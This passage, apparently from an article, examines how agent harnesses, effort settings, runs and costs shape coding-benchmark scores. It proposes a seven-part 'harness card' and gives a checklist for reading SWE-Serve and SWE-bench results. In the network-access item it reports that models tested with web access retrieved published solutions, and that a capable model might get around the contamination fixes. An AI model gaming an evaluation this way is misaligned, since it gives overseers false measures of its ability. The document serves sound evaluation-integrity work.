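| Unnamed model, Terminal-Bench 2.0, +13.7 points | LangChain | The company was improving its own harness |
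| Unnamed model, Terminal-Bench 2, 76.4% | *Meta-Harness* | This is a score, with no starting point to measure a gain from |
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2, +7.3 points | *Agentic Harness Engineering* | The gain was only 2.3 points at two other effort settings |
| "Coding benchmarks", about tenfold | Bölük | One model, compared with an edit format that suited it badly |
| Agent tasks, 80% to 100% | Vercel | The company reports on its own agent, and the change was to remove 13 of 15 tools |
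| Various models, SWE-Bench Pro, +2.1 to 2.2 points | Morph | Morph sells the search tool it tested |

The Grok 4 entry is the weakest. Its higher figure, 72–75%, is for a harness built by xAI, Grok's developer, yet the paper cites nothing from xAI. The figures may be correct, but the Anthropic source cannot support them.

Zhang and colleagues correctly cite the Epoch AI essay for differences between harnesses on Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. They also repeat its statement that the harness has the single biggest impact on performance, but they leave out a later passage that calls the company hosting the model the biggest source of variation, especially for open-weight models.

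The request for disclosure is still reasonable, because disclosure would have made the table much easier to check. Zhang and colleagues propose a seven-part "harness card" and illustrate it with the full harness from their grid.

| Part | What to disclose | Example from the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Environment, network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
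| Tools | Which tools the model sees, how errors appear | Task-relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, what the harness shortens or retrieves | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarized |
| Scheduling | When the agent retries, backtracks or stops | Three retries, return to one of the last three saved states |
| Observability | Which records others can inspect | Full logs, ten saved states |
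| Verification | Which checks run before submission | Self-checking, validation of all output |
| Governance | What the agent has permission to do | A list of allowed tools |

They also ask for log-based measures, such as how often an agent recovers within a few steps of an error. These could show why one harness does better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate them for their own grid. The card also has no field for the model's effort setting, the number of runs or the cost, all of which a reader needs.

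### Reading a published score

Some boards already publish many of these details. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, lists the harness next to each model, marks the results its team has reproduced and gives the range of scores when an agent ran more than once. Williams and colleagues describe their setup more fully than most. To interpret a score, a reader should look for the following:

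- The harness and its version number. Williams and colleagues name mini-SWE-agent 2.4.3, which lets others repeat the test with the same code.
- The tools the model could use. "Bash-only" and "with a file editor" are different tests for a model that edits badly through a shell.
- The effort setting. Moving Claude Opus 5 from high to maximum effort on SWE-Serve raised its score from 74% to 75% and its cost per task from $9.89 to $17.40. Labels don't carry over between boards, either. On the Princeton board, "high" means 4,096 reasoning tokens for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI.
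- The limits on steps, time and tokens, and how often agents reached them. SWE-Serve allows 350 steps or 210 minutes, and only 42 of 1,749 attempts in its main ranking failed because they ran out of either.
- Network access and repository history. In a trial of SWE-Serve with the web open, all three models tested retrieved material from the published solutions. CAIS blocks GitHub's main addresses and hides the old repository history in an obscure folder, though it warns that a capable model might get around its fixes.
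- The number of runs and how the evaluator combined them. On SWE-Serve, DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort and GPT-5.6 Luna at its second-highest setting both averaged 55%, but DeepSeek solved 74% of the tasks at least once in three runs and Luna 64%.
- The cost and how the evaluator calculated it. Four models tied at 64% on SWE-Serve, with costs from $0.95 to $7.24 per task. The Princeton board ignores discounts for cached text, so its costs look higher than a real bill.
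- The tasks included. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out those 16 tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points, but in the worst case it could move a score by 3.2.

SWE-Serve's main ranking shows each model at its best effort setting. Five models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, ran at five settings each, while the other six ran at one. The highest of five scores tends to be slightly inflated by luck, so the ranking slightly favors those two companies. The bias can't be large for Claude Opus 5, because its second-best setting scored within about a point of its best.
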